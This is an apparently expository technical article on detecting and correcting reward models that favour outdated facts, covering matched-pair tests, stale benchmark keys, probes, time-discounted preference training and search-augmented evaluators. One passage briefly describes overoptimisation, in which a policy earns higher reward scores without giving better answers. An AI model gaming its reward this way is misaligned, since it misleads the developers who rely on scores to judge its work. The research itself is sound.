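A developer can test a reward model for stale reward by comparing its scores for a formerly correct answer and a currently correct answer to the same question. The test requires a list of facts with known dates of change, but no raters or access to the weights. The closest published test, by Hossain and colleagues, compared the probabilities that language models assigned to old and new names, and its design can also be used with reward scores.

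### Building matched pairs

The facts should come from a source that records when each answer started and stopped being correct. Hossain and colleagues kept a change of officeholder from Wikidata only if the new holder took over as the old one left, the old one had served for a minimum time, and only one person could hold the office at a time. The 2025 change of pope would fail the first check because the office was vacant for 17 days between Francis and Leo XIV.

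*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from any database with start and end dates. For example, if a country and a role identify one person at any given time, a program can write the question and look up the answer. Updating the database also updates the answers, so a hospital or a law firm could build a test from its own records. GPT-4o turned the database queries into plain English correctly 91.5% of the time, so a person should still check the wording.

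Two papers provide data that could help detect stale reward. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar) provides a benchmark of facts that changed after a model's knowledge cutoff, and *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes) provides two sets of questions for studying outdated medical knowledge.

In a test for stale reward, the new answer should never have been correct before. The US presidency is a poor test item because Trump also held the office from 2017 to 2021. A reward model trained on ratings from 2019 might score "Donald Trump" above the outdated answer and appear current.

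The two answers should be the same sentence with only the name or number changed, because small differences in wording can affect the score even when both answers are right. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, "Rome" scored higher than "It is Rome". Style can also interfere with facts during training. In an experiment on changed facts, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) found that standard direct preference optimisation, using pairs that mostly differed only in style, suppressed knowledge the model had just acquired. The model's overall score fell to 0.738, lower than before preference training, while a method designed to remove the effect of style reached 0.982.

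The developer then scores both answers after each of these prompts:

- the question without a date, such as "Who is the secretary general of NATO?"
- the question with a date before the change, such as "As of March 2022, who was the secretary general of NATO?"
- the question with a date after the change
- an unrelated question that neither answer fits, such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?"

### Reading the scores

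As before, the reward margin d is the old answer's score minus the new answer's. The stale-preference rate is the share of changed facts for which d is positive on the undated prompt:

stale-preference rate = changed facts with d > 0 on the undated prompt / all changed facts tested

The facts in this table are real, but the margins are invented:

| Question (old answer / new answer) | No date | Date before the change | Date after the change | Unrelated question |
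|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO secretary general (Jens Stoltenberg / Mark Rutte) | +1.1 | +1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| UK monarch (Elizabeth II / Charles III) | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Number of countries in the euro area (20 / 21) | −0.6 | +0.9 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Most populous country (China / India) | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Two of the four undated margins are positive, so the stale-preference rate is 50%. The other columns suggest different causes for the two failures.

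On the NATO question, the reward model ranks both names correctly when the prompt includes a date. It has apparently learned about Rutte but treats an undated question as if Stoltenberg were still in office. On the monarch question, the date makes almost no difference. "Elizabeth II" leads by nearly as much on the unrelated question about *Middlemarch*, so the reward model may simply favour a familiar name. If the margin there had been near zero, a more likely explanation would be that the model hadn't learned about Charles's accession.

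A reward model could plausibly favor a name because it is familiar. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models tended to give higher scores to more common words. The association was significant in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing, and in seven when it asked for the worst. After a 70-year reign, Elizabeth's name probably appears in far more text than her son's does as king. A higher score for Elizabeth would still count as stale reward, whatever its cause.

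The population question reveals a fault that the stale-preference rate does not measure. The reward model scores India higher even when the prompt asks about a year when China had more people. It may favour newer answers in general and get the current question right by luck.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) suggests a way to summarise these differences. It measures how much less a language model relies on a document that has gone out of date. The equivalent for a reward model is the margin with the earlier date minus the margin with the later one. A constant preference for one name cancels out, because both margins include it. The result is 2.3 for NATO, 1.7 for the euro area and only 0.2 for the other two.

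Unchanged facts show how often the reward model makes similar mistakes when nothing has changed:

- Former holders: compare the current holder of an office that last changed hands long before the ratings began with the previous holder. If the reward model prefers the previous holder in 20% of these pairs, a stale-preference rate of 30% is only 10 points above its normal error rate.
- New names: compare a correct answer that hasn't changed for years with a wrong one that has recently become prominent. A reward model that likes new answers will often choose the wrong one.
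- Length: put each name in both a short sentence and a long one, then score all four. If the longer sentence wins regardless of the name, length is affecting the result.

*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels questions by how often their answers change, which helps developers choose both the changed facts and the controls. It also found that language models were poor at making fine distinctions in how often answers change, so a developer shouldn't rely on one to choose the controls. The test needs many more than four facts. With 200 facts and a rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

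Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, used a similar measure on a language model trained to store dated facts. For 100 changed facts, the model gave the new answer a higher probability after the change in 95% of cases, and the old answer a higher probability before it in 99%. In a later experiment, the researchers asked models to write their own answers when the length of time since the change was one they hadn't seen in training. None of the models trained this way answered correctly both before and after the change for any of 62 facts.

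A model can choose well between two given answers and still fail a harder test. A reward model only scores answers, but it must score whatever the policy writes. It would be sensible to add a third answer, such as a refusal or an earlier office-holder, and to count a fact as passed only if the reward model ranks the answers correctly both before and after the change.

### Outdated answer keys

Developers usually test a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, and if the answer key is old, the result can be misleading. *When Benchmarks Age* measured how often this affects language models, using five factuality benchmarks and eight models. The researchers selected time-sensitive questions, meaning those with factual answers that can change, and searched the web for current answers in July 2025. They then calculated three measures on those questions:

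- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of questions where the benchmark's answer differs from the current one.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share where a model gives the current answer but the benchmark marks it wrong.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share of model answers that match the current answer minus the share that match the benchmark's.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Dataset Drift Score | Evaluation Misleading Rate for GPT-4o-mini |
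|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% |

Across eight models, the misleading rate ranged from 7.6% to 24.1%. The alignment gap was positive in 70% of cases, meaning that the model agreed with current facts more often than with the benchmark. One benchmark, SelfAware, still lists China as the most populous country, so it marks "India" wrong.

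Two of the drift scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer 77.8% of the time, and the benchmark marked only 17.1% wrong, so about 61% of the model's answers matched both. The benchmark's answer should be up to date in those cases, so at most about 39% of the benchmark's answers can be outdated, not 64%. If the figures for Natural Questions are right, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to almost every question where the benchmark's answer was outdated, but to only 17% of the others. The language model that judged whether two answers stated the same fact may have made mistakes, and the drift scores themselves may also contain an error. Human checkers accepted only 89.5% of a sample of the answers found by web search, so some answers that the study counted as outdated may still be correct.

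A peer reviewer of *When Benchmarks Age* multiplied the first two columns and found that outdated answers made up only 0.8 to 8.8% of each whole benchmark. The researchers replied that the effect should be measured on the time-sensitive questions, where it occurs. The reviewer's figure is right for judging how much an overall score might change, but a test for stale reward needs the time-sensitive questions, because the rest of the benchmark can hide the problem.

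A small share of outdated answers in a benchmark's key can change which reward model scores higher. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 preference pairs, and the key is outdated for 30 of them. Two reward models are each right on 85% of the other 970. The stale model prefers the old answer in 27 of the 30 pairs and the current model in 3, so the stale model scores 2.4 percentage points higher.

| Reward model | Accuracy with the old key | Accuracy with a corrected key |
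|---|---|---|
| Stale | 85.2% | 82.8% |
| Current | 82.8% | 85.2% |

A developer using the old key would choose the stale model. They might also retrain a reward model on newer ratings, see its accuracy fall by 2.4 points and conclude that the new ratings were worse.

Correcting an answer key can be inexpensive. The researchers told the reviewer that they spent $49.53 to find current answers to 798 questions, or about 6 cents per question. That doesn't include the time people need to check the answers.

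### Auditing labels by age

If the matched pairs reveal stale reward, an audit of the training data can help explain it. Son and colleagues assume that every preference pair includes the date when someone expressed the preference. With that date, an auditor can match prompts about the present to a list of changed facts and mark whether each label came before or after the change.

If a preference label has no recorded date, an auditor can often narrow down when the rater made it. The rater can't have chosen before the models that wrote the answers existed, before any event mentioned in the answers, or after the dataset was published. If a fact changed outside this range, the auditor knows whether the label came before or after the change, but if it changed within the range, somebody has to check the label.

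When an LLM judge supplies the labels, its knowledge cutoff matters more than the date of its verdict. *LLMLagBench* showed that this cutoff can be uncertain. One method estimates it from the probabilities a model assigns to text, but the auditor needs access to those probabilities, which usually means an open model.

Counting old labels doesn't measure how stale the reward is. Many of those labels may not compare the old answer with the new one, and the base model's stored knowledge also affects the scores.

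### Plotting accuracy against the age of the ratings

Developers can also keep a finished reward model's weights fixed, collect new ratings every month, and plot how often the model agrees with the new ratings against the time since its last training rating. Keswani and colleagues did this on a small scale for choices about kidney patients, measuring error in batches of ten questions. If a dataset's ratings are already dated, developers can get a similar plot without buying new ones by training on the earlier pairs and testing on each later month.

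The plot needs a separate line for changed facts. If pairs about changed facts make up 1% of the new pairs, and the reward model's accuracy on them falls from 85% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.65 points, which a developer could easily miss or mistake for a change in taste. The separate line should show a sudden drop at the date of the change, while preference drift would usually lower accuracy on unchanged facts too.

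Retests and frozen reference models can help account for inconsistent raters and rising standards. But new ratings are a poor substitute for a reliable source that gives dates. If most raters haven't heard about a change, they will agree with the stale reward model, and its accuracy will look stable.

### Detecting outdated knowledge inside a model

All of these tests require somebody to know which facts have changed, or to ask raters who might know. A detector that reads a model's internal state could help to find changes that nobody has listed. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, an earlier version of *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, built one for six open language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners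 of companies. They sorted the answers into five main classes:

| Class | Has the fact changed since the model's cutoff? | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The correct holder |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder |
| Stale recall | Yes | Somebody who had left before the cutoff |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list of holders |

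Obsolete-current is the closest to stale reward, because the answer was correct when the model's training text ended.

For each answer, the researchers recorded the model's internal state at the first meaningful token. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the values in that state, to predict whether the fact had changed since the cutoff. No fact appeared in both the training and test sets. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, was 0.83 to 0.95. Methods based on the model's uncertainty or on signs of general correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57, close to chance.

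These figures already account for the possibility that a probe could score well using the year alone, since a question about 2026 is more likely to involve a changed fact than one about 2015. When the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, the average AUROC fell by 0.07.

In another test, Elbadry and colleagues gave two models identical questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The older model's probe gave the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8% of comparisons. They conclude that the score reflects each model's knowledge rather than some feature of the question. The result is good evidence for this but doesn't fully establish it, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff.

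A model also can't know about events that happened after its training text ended, so the probe must be relying on something else. It may be relying on signs that a change was likely, such as a coach's long tenure. Such a probe could help decide which facts to check, but it couldn't confirm that a particular fact had changed.

Hossain and colleagues' detectors did much worse, but at a different task, finding cases where a model had learned both names and preferred the old one. They read the model's internal state at the end of the question, before any answer. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that success depends heavily on what a detector is built to find and where it reads the model's state.

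Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when changed facts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts concern a changed fact, and a detector flags 80% of those and 15% of the rest. It would flag 40 prompts correctly and about 142 incorrectly.

### Could a probe work on a reward model?

A reward model doesn't write answers, but a researcher could give it the old answer and record its internal state at the first token of the name. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the score for "It is Rome" rose sharply once the correct answer appeared, so at least one reward model's internal state reflects correctness at that point. However, unlike ordinary reward models, that model was trained to give meaningful scores partway through an answer.

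A reward model would need its own version of Elbadry and colleagues' probe, with its own set of labelled facts. The original probe read a language model's internal state while the model was giving its own answer, but a reward model often scores answers that its base model would never have written. Training on preference pairs also changes the internal state.

The probe might also detect something that has no effect on the score. When the researchers removed one direction associated with outdated facts from the models' internal states, none of Llama-2's 300 answers changed, and fewer than 10% changed in three other models. A reward model could likewise contain a signal that a fact is outdated and still give the old answer a higher score.

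A researcher could use the matched pairs to check this by training a probe on some changed facts, then testing whether it predicts which of the others have a positive undated margin. Until someone does that, a probe's output on a reward model is at most a reason to look more closely at a fact.

### Choosing a test

| Test | Dated source of truth | New ratings | Access to the model or data | What it can miss |
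|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched dated pairs | Required | Not required | Scores only | Changed facts that aren't on the list |
| Audit of label age | Required | Not required | Training pairs, preferably with dates | Outdated knowledge from the base model |
| Accuracy over time | Required to separate changed facts | Required, unless later dated pairs exist | Scores only | Changes that raters haven't heard about |
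| Internal probe | Required for training the probe | Not required | Weights | Unknown for reward models |

Matched pairs are the best test to start with, because they measure stale reward directly and an outsider can run them on any reward model that returns scores. If they show a stale margin, the audit can suggest whether it comes from the ratings or the base model. Many old labels favouring the former answer over the current one would suggest the ratings, while a lack of any relevant labels would suggest the base model. To confirm either explanation, the developer would have to change only the labels or only the base model and run the matched pairs again.

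## Correcting the score by dating and reweighting the ratings

When old ratings cause stale reward, a developer can keep them in the training data but give them less weight. The simplest way is to reduce each rating's weight as it ages, as Stack Overflow's Trending order does with votes. The developer needs a date for every rating, but doesn't need a list of the facts that have changed.

### A reward that depends on time

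Son and colleagues start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which scores can change. Write r(x, y, t) for the score of answer y to prompt x under the preferences of time step t. Then

P(A preferred to B, given x and t) = σ( r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t) )

A choice of Biden over Trump in 2023 is direct evidence about the reward in 2023, but only weak evidence about the reward in 2026. A developer could try to estimate a separate reward for every month, but few ratings would be available for each one. Son and colleagues estimate only the current reward and let older ratings influence it less. If the current step is T and the rater chose at step t, the loss for that pair is

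L = −γ^(T − t − 1) log σ( r(x, chosen, T) − r(x, rejected, T) )

The discount γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Ratings from the latest step, T − 1, get full weight. With γ at 0.95, a rating ten steps older has 60% of that weight, and one fifty steps older has 8%. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary loss.

This loss could train a standard reward model. Son and colleagues use it in their variant of direct preference optimisation, Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO). In both cases the date affects only the weight of a rating, and the finished model never receives a date as input.

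### How long the reward stays stale

The half-life is the number of steps in which a rating loses half its weight, and it equals log 2 / (−log γ). Suppose that ratings have arrived at a constant rate for a long time, and that a share p of raters choose the correct answer both before and after a fact changes. By s steps after the change, the older ratings hold a share γ^s of the total weight and the newer ones hold 1 − γ^s. The margin between the old and new answers is then

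d = log( [pγ^s + (1 − p)(1 − γ^s)] / [(1 − p)γ^s + p(1 − γ^s)] )

The margin reaches zero when γ^s is one half, so the reward stops being stale one half-life after the fact changes, regardless of the size of the majority. With p at 0.9, the margin starts at 2.20 and falls to −1.39 after three half-lives. Without discounting, reaching −1.39 took 7,000 new comparisons against 1,000 old ones.

If a developer collected ratings for two years before the change, weighting them with a half-life of six months shortens the lag from two years to 5.7 months. The lag is slightly less than one half-life because the ratings go back only two years before the change.

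If only a share q of raters choose the new answer after the change, because some haven't heard the news, a developer with a long history has to wait for

half-life × log₂( 1 + (2p − 1)/(2q − 1) )

With p at 0.9 and q at 0.6, that is 2.3 half-lives. If q is 50% or lower, no discount is strong enough.

Discounting also can't reverse the order of two answers that nobody has compared since the change. It multiplies all the old labels on that pair by the same factor, which leaves the ratio of wins at 9 to 1 and the fitted margin at 2.20. In a full reward model, those labels would lose influence relative to the rest of the data, so the score would depend more on the base model's stored knowledge, which may also favour the old answer.

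### What discounting costs

A weighted average is noisier than a plain average of the same number of ratings. Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of ratings, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If ratings are equally spaced and each has γ times the weight of the next, a long history gives

effective number = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

This is 199 when γ is 0.99 and 1,999 when γ is 0.999, however many ratings the developer has collected. It is about 2.9 times the number of ratings that arrive in one half-life.

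Suppose a developer has bought 1,000 ratings a month for five years. With a six-month half-life, the effective number of ratings is about 17,300 out of 60,000. Shortening the half-life to three months halves the lag, but it also halves the effective number to about 8,700.

The loss is worst for questions that raters seldom see. With a six-month half-life, ten correct ratings from four years ago together carry about 4% of the weight of one rating made today. One careless new rating could therefore outweigh all ten, even when the correct answer hasn't changed.

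Son and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the same trade-off. If the discount is chosen to suit the amount of drift, the trained policy's average reward under today's preferences approaches the best achievable as ratings accumulate. This holds whether the drift is gradual or happens in one jump. The proof covers log-linear policies, which compute an answer's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. It assumes that the total drift has a known limit, that there are some ratings from every time step, and that the reference policy explores the possible answers widely enough.

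The guaranteed gap shrinks with the fourth root of the number of ratings, so halving it takes about 16 times as many ratings. Under comparable guarantees for preferences that never change, halving the gap takes about four times as many. The guarantee applies to average reward over all prompts, so a policy could satisfy it and still get individual prompts wrong, such as a question about who is president.

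### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial preferences with eight adjustable parameters. They generated 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps, kept the preferences fixed for the first third, rotated them gradually during the second, and fixed them again for the last. NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did clearly worse.

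A sliding window, which ignores ratings older than a set age, eventually did as well as NS-DPO when it covered the last 33 steps, the period after the drift had finished. A shorter window slowed training, and a longer one included conflicting ratings and lowered accuracy. A sharp cutoff can therefore work well, but the developer has to know roughly where to put it.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three datasets with simulated drift and compared their method with ordinary DPO and with IPO, a related method that also trains directly on preference pairs. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the trained policy ranks in the same order as the latest preferences.

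| Source of the prompts and answers | Earlier preferences | Later preferences | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, survey questions on world issues | US respondents | Respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual |
| UltraFeedback | The reward model PairRM | The reward model ArmoRM | Sudden, at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100 |
| The "harmless" part of HH-RLHF | ArmoRM's helpfulness score | ArmoRM's safety score | Sudden or gradual |

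On the survey questions, NS-DPO scored above 60% and the ordinary methods around 55%. On HH-RLHF with gradual drift, it beat DPO by more than 10 percentage points. The advantage reached about 20 points when a sudden, recent change had reversed most labels. On UltraFeedback without drift, NS-DPO matched DPO.

The half-life formula agrees with the UltraFeedback results. With γ at 0.95, the half-life is 13.5 steps. If the preferences change at step 81, the newer labels make up only 20% of the data but 64% of the discounted weight, so NS-DPO should follow the new preferences, while DPO should follow the old ones. If the change came at step 95, the newer labels would have about 27% of the weight, and the formula predicts that NS-DPO would still follow the old preferences. None of the tests had a change that recent.

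In the HH-RLHF experiment with a sudden change, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change. Their rule reduces the weight of every label from before the change to under 1% of the newest label's weight. A developer whose ratings cover many facts that change on different dates couldn't choose one γ that does this for all of them.

These experiments also involve far more disagreement than changed facts would cause. On UltraFeedback, the researchers built training sets in which PairRM and ArmoRM disagreed on 50% to 100% of pairs, and NS-DPO did about as well as DPO when the share was 70% or lower. If changed facts affect 1% of pairs, overall accuracy would probably not show whether discounting had helped.

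The simulated changes are also easier to generalise from than changes in facts. A model can learn from thousands of other prompts that raters now prefer safety to helpfulness, but it can't learn who the new secretary general of NATO is from ratings about other offices. The experiments are good evidence that discounting helps a policy follow a broad change in preferences, but they didn't test it on changes in facts.

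The result without drift doesn't fully resolve the concern about lost information either. With 10,000 training pairs and γ at 0.95, the effective number was roughly 3,900. That was apparently enough to learn a general preference that many pairs illustrate, but a fact that appears in only three pairs could still be lost if those pairs get little weight.

### Forgetting only what has changed

In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) studied the case where some preferences change and others don't. Their system is a small neural network that learns each user's preferences and picks one of four chatbot answers to show. They trained it on ratings from 1,500 people in the PRISM dataset, then inverted the ratings of a quarter, half or three-quarters of them, so that these people's favourite answers became their lowest rated. The network kept learning from ratings of the answers it picked.

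Systems of this kind track how much evidence they have about different features of users and answers, and try unfamiliar options where evidence is thin. Normally their confidence only grows. When a prediction is worse than usual for a given user, PEARL lowers its confidence only for the combination of features involved in the error, and the network then tries alternatives there.

The table gives average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, when half the users' ratings were inverted.

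| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| The same method without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Updating, but always picking the highest-scoring answer | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Picking at random | 0.542 |
| No updating | 0.541 |

The researchers also tried uniform discounting. A mild discount did no better than the version without selective forgetting, and a stronger one scored about 6 points below PEARL. They explain this by calculating that if preferences change along 5 of the network's 128 internal dimensions, uniform forgetting has to add about 25 times as much uncertainty as selective forgetting for the same recovery. The calculation assumes the network was about equally confident in every dimension.

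Updating mattered more than how the system forgot. Without updating, the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual reward) was 0.37 with half the users inverted and 0.42 with three-quarters inverted. PEARL reduced it to about 0.01, but the method that always picked the highest-scoring answer reduced it to between 0.011 and 0.014, so selective forgetting can't explain the improvement.

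Selective forgetting also helped least when few users had changed, adding only 0.2 points when a quarter of them were inverted, compared with 2.5 when half were. This is discouraging for changed facts, which would normally affect a much smaller share of ratings. The sliding window and discounting in these comparisons lowered the network's confidence, which determines what it tries next, while all the updating methods trained on the same limited set of recent ratings. The results therefore don't directly compare PEARL with a discounted loss like Son and colleagues'.

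### Most old ratings are still right

A rating's age shows how long a fact has had to change, but most facts don't change in a few years. In the example with 60,000 ratings, suppose 1%, or 600, favour an answer that is now wrong. Removing those 600 leaves 59,400 ratings at full weight. Discounting all the ratings by age, with a six-month half-life, leaves an effective 17,300 ratings and still counts the 600, though at reduced weight.

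Discounting ratings by age works even for changes the developer hasn't noticed, provided that new raters know about them. It also follows changes in taste, which may not be listed anywhere. But when the developer knows the date a fact changed, that date is better information than the rating's age.

One compromise is to discount old ratings at a rate that depends on their topic. Ratings about the boiling point of water could keep their full weight, while those about office-holders might have a half-life of six months. If an office changes hands every four years, the reward for answers about who holds it would then be out of date about an eighth of the time. PEARL's calculation supports the general idea of limiting forgetting to the part of the data that changes.

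Half-lives are hard to choose. If a developer gives the British monarchy a half-life of ten years because monarchs usually reign for a long time, the reward could stay stale for almost ten years after a new monarch takes the throne. A short half-life would discard decades of correct ratings. People would also have to set or check the categories, since language models judge such differences poorly.

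Removing or relabelling the affected pairs avoids this choice. Take the earlier example of 1,000 old comparisons, of which Biden won 900, and 100 new ones, of which Trump won 90:

| Treatment of the old labels | Weighted wins for Biden | Weighted wins for Trump | Margin, Biden minus Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them at full weight | 910 | 190 | 1.57 |
| Halve their weight | 460 | 140 | 1.19 |
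| Remove them | 10 | 90 | −2.20 |
| Swap the winner and loser | 110 | 990 | −2.20 |

The developer would have to cut the old labels' weight to 10% just to make the two names tie. Removing the old labels corrects the order at once but leaves only 100 ratings. Swapping them keeps the number of ratings high, but the swapped ratings are based on the developer's knowledge that the correct answer has changed, so they aren't independent evidence of what people prefer today.

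Some labels on pairs that mention Biden are still right, either because the prompt asks about 2022 or because the rater was choosing the more courteous of two answers that both name him. A developer therefore shouldn't swap all of these labels, and can mark a pair as outdated only after checking that the prompt is about the present and that the two answers disagree on the changed fact.

The current answer may also be missing from the old pairs. Raters in 2021 probably saw few answers naming Charles III as king, so there would be few labels to swap. They would have seen many pairs in which "Elizabeth II" beat a refusal or a mistake. The developer could edit the name in the winning answer and keep the label, which would preserve what the rater's choice shows about style. The developer would also need to edit other details in the answer, such as "Her Majesty" or the length of the reign, and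 add pairs in which the new name beats the old one, since the edited pairs never compare the two.

Correcting a few labels can also affect other prompts, as in Wang, Donoway and Murfet's reweighting experiment, so the developer should include questions about the past when testing the retrained model.

### Giving the reward model the date

A developer could instead add the date of the rating to each old prompt, as in "It is March 2023. Who is the president?", and add today's date whenever the reward model scores a new answer. The old labels would stay correct and keep their full weight, and the model could use the same training data for questions about the past and the present.

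Son and colleagues tried a simple form of this by adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, but it made no meaningful difference on the survey questions. The test used step 101, which hadn't appeared in training, so the model had to learn how opinions were changing and apply that to a new step and new questions. Actual dates might work better than step numbers, because language models have read about what happened on those dates. But the experiments on verb tense suggested that a model may not treat what it learned in training as old, even when it can repeat a date from its prompt.

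Siavoshian and colleagues trained for the reversal more directly. Their language model received the time as a set of numbers that adjusted its internal activations. For each changed fact, the loss penalised the model unless it favoured the old answer by a minimum amount before the change and the new answer by the same amount after it. Applied to a reward model, where d is the old answer's score minus the new one's, the loss would be

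L = max(0, μ − d before the change) + max(0, μ + d after the change)

Here μ is the required lead. If μ is 1, the invented margins from the test for stale reward give a loss of 0.3 for the NATO question (margins of +1.6 and −0.7) and 1.8 for the monarch question (+1.0 and +0.8). Training would therefore concentrate on the monarch question.

In a test on 25 changed facts, a model given the time but trained without this loss favoured the new answer after the change in only 38% of cases. With the loss, it did so in 82%, averaged over just two training runs. The method also worked on facts the base model already knew. After training on invented replacements for these facts, the model favoured the replacement in 96 to 100% of cases for dates after the supposed change, and the original in 99% for dates before it. This suggests that training can overcome stored knowledge when it includes both answers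 and the date.

The models succeeded only at times that had been used in training, and they failed on all 62 facts in the later test with an unfamiliar length of time. The added loss produced the right preferences on familiar dates but evidently didn't teach the models a general rule about when each fact applied. A reward model might do better, since it only has to rank two answers. But a developer would use it on dates later than any in its training data, so testing it on unseen dates is essential.

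Siavoshian and colleagues instead put all the dated records up to the time of the question into the prompt. An ordinary language model then answered correctly both before and after the change for 59 of the 62 facts. With only the four most relevant records in the prompt, it did so for all 62.

Dating the old prompts would therefore stop their labels from being wrong, but it wouldn't supply answers missing from the training data. A reward model that has learned who was president in 2023 still needs a source for who is president in 2026.

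### New outputs and old labels

Developers also retrain reward models to keep up with changes in how the policy writes. Otherwise the policy can earn higher scores without giving better answers, a problem called overoptimisation.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address this without collecting new ratings. They give each existing pair more weight if the current policy is more likely to write its two answers than the original policy was:

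weight = (current probability of A × current probability of B) / (original probability of A × original probability of B)

The method retrains the reward model with these weights, trains the policy further, and repeats both steps. When the policy summarised Reddit posts, a larger reward model, used in place of human judges, scored its summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after standard training.

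Much of that gain may have come from another part of the method, which penalises the policy for moving away from its most recent version instead of its original one. In a single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The researchers also had to flatten the weights heavily to keep training stable, raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a billion into about 1.02.

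The derivation has a more basic limitation when a fact has changed. The full weight includes the probability that a rater prefers A to B, both now and when the rating was made. Ackermann and colleagues cancel these two terms, which is correct only if preferences haven't changed. All 1,000 comparisons of the same Biden and Trump answers therefore get the same weight, whichever answer the rater preferred, and the margin stays at log 9.

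Keeping those terms would correct it. If raters chose Biden 90% of the time before the change and do so 10% of the time now, each label for Biden should get a weight of 1/9 and each label for Trump a weight of 9. With 1,000 labels, Biden's 900 wins would count as 100 and Trump's 100 would count as 900. But the developer needs to know today's preferences to calculate these weights, and could use that knowledge to relabel the pairs instead. Reweighting is also noisier, because the 100 labels for Trump would carry 90% of the total weight, which reduces the effective number of ratings from 1,000 to about 123.

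Many developers collect new ratings on the latest policy's answers and repeat the cycle. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared training each new reward model on ratings from the latest round only, from every round together, or from a sample of every round that kept the total size constant. They ran four rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters, and a reward model of 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of people. Each round added ratings on 1,000 instructions.

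Pooling every round worked much better than the alternatives. Gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Because the same reward model supplied the labels throughout, no old label could go out of date. The result is a good reason to keep old ratings when preferences are stable, but it can't show whether pooling is best after a fact has changed.

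The accumulated-vote formula predicts that the pooled ratings will lag when a fact changes. If a fact changes after round three, and every round contains equally many comparisons of the old and new answers, the pooled ratings tie after round six and favour the new answer only from round seven. Training on the latest round alone would correct the order in round four, but it would discard the information that made pooling work so well. Pooling everything except the pairs that involve the changed fact would avoid both problems.

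Fresh ratings may also include too few comparisons between the current answer and the outdated one. If the policy gives the current answer with probability c, two independently sampled answers disagree on the fact with probability 2c(1 − c). In the earlier example, training against an outdated reward model had left the policy giving the right answer 14% of the time, so 24% of pairs would include both names. At 1%, only about 2% would. Even raters who know the new fact can't choose an answer they aren't shown, so the developer may have to write the current answer by hand and add it to the next round.

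## Correcting the score by giving the evaluator current evidence

Reweighting can't help if the ratings don't contain the current answer. A developer can instead let the evaluator look up the answer while it scores. The score then depends on both the evaluator's weights and what the search finds that day, so it can become current without retraining.

### From a claim to a score

This approach goes back to Themis, a reward model with access to tools such as a calculator, a calendar and Google search. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, observed that human raters often look things up, while an ordinary reward model has only its stored knowledge. Given a question about who leads NATO and an answer naming its former secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, Themis would work through these steps:

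1. It decides whether the answer contains something to check.
2. It writes a query, such as "current NATO secretary general".
3. It receives the search result.
4. It writes a short explanation of how the result bears on the answer.
5. A final layer turns all of this into one number.

The score is r(x, y, c) instead of r(x, y), where c is the text from the first four steps. Li and colleagues train the model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, plus terms that teach it to write the steps. How much the evidence affects the score, compared with tone or length, depends on the training pairs.

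RewardAgent keeps the evidence and the preference score separate. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, have a language model list the facts on which two answers differ, write queries about them, gather evidence and give each answer a 0 or a 1. They add this to the score from an ordinary reward model called ArmoRM:

total reward = λ × preference score + w × factual check

Another check, with its own weight, covers explicit instructions such as a word limit. The researchers set all the weights to 1.

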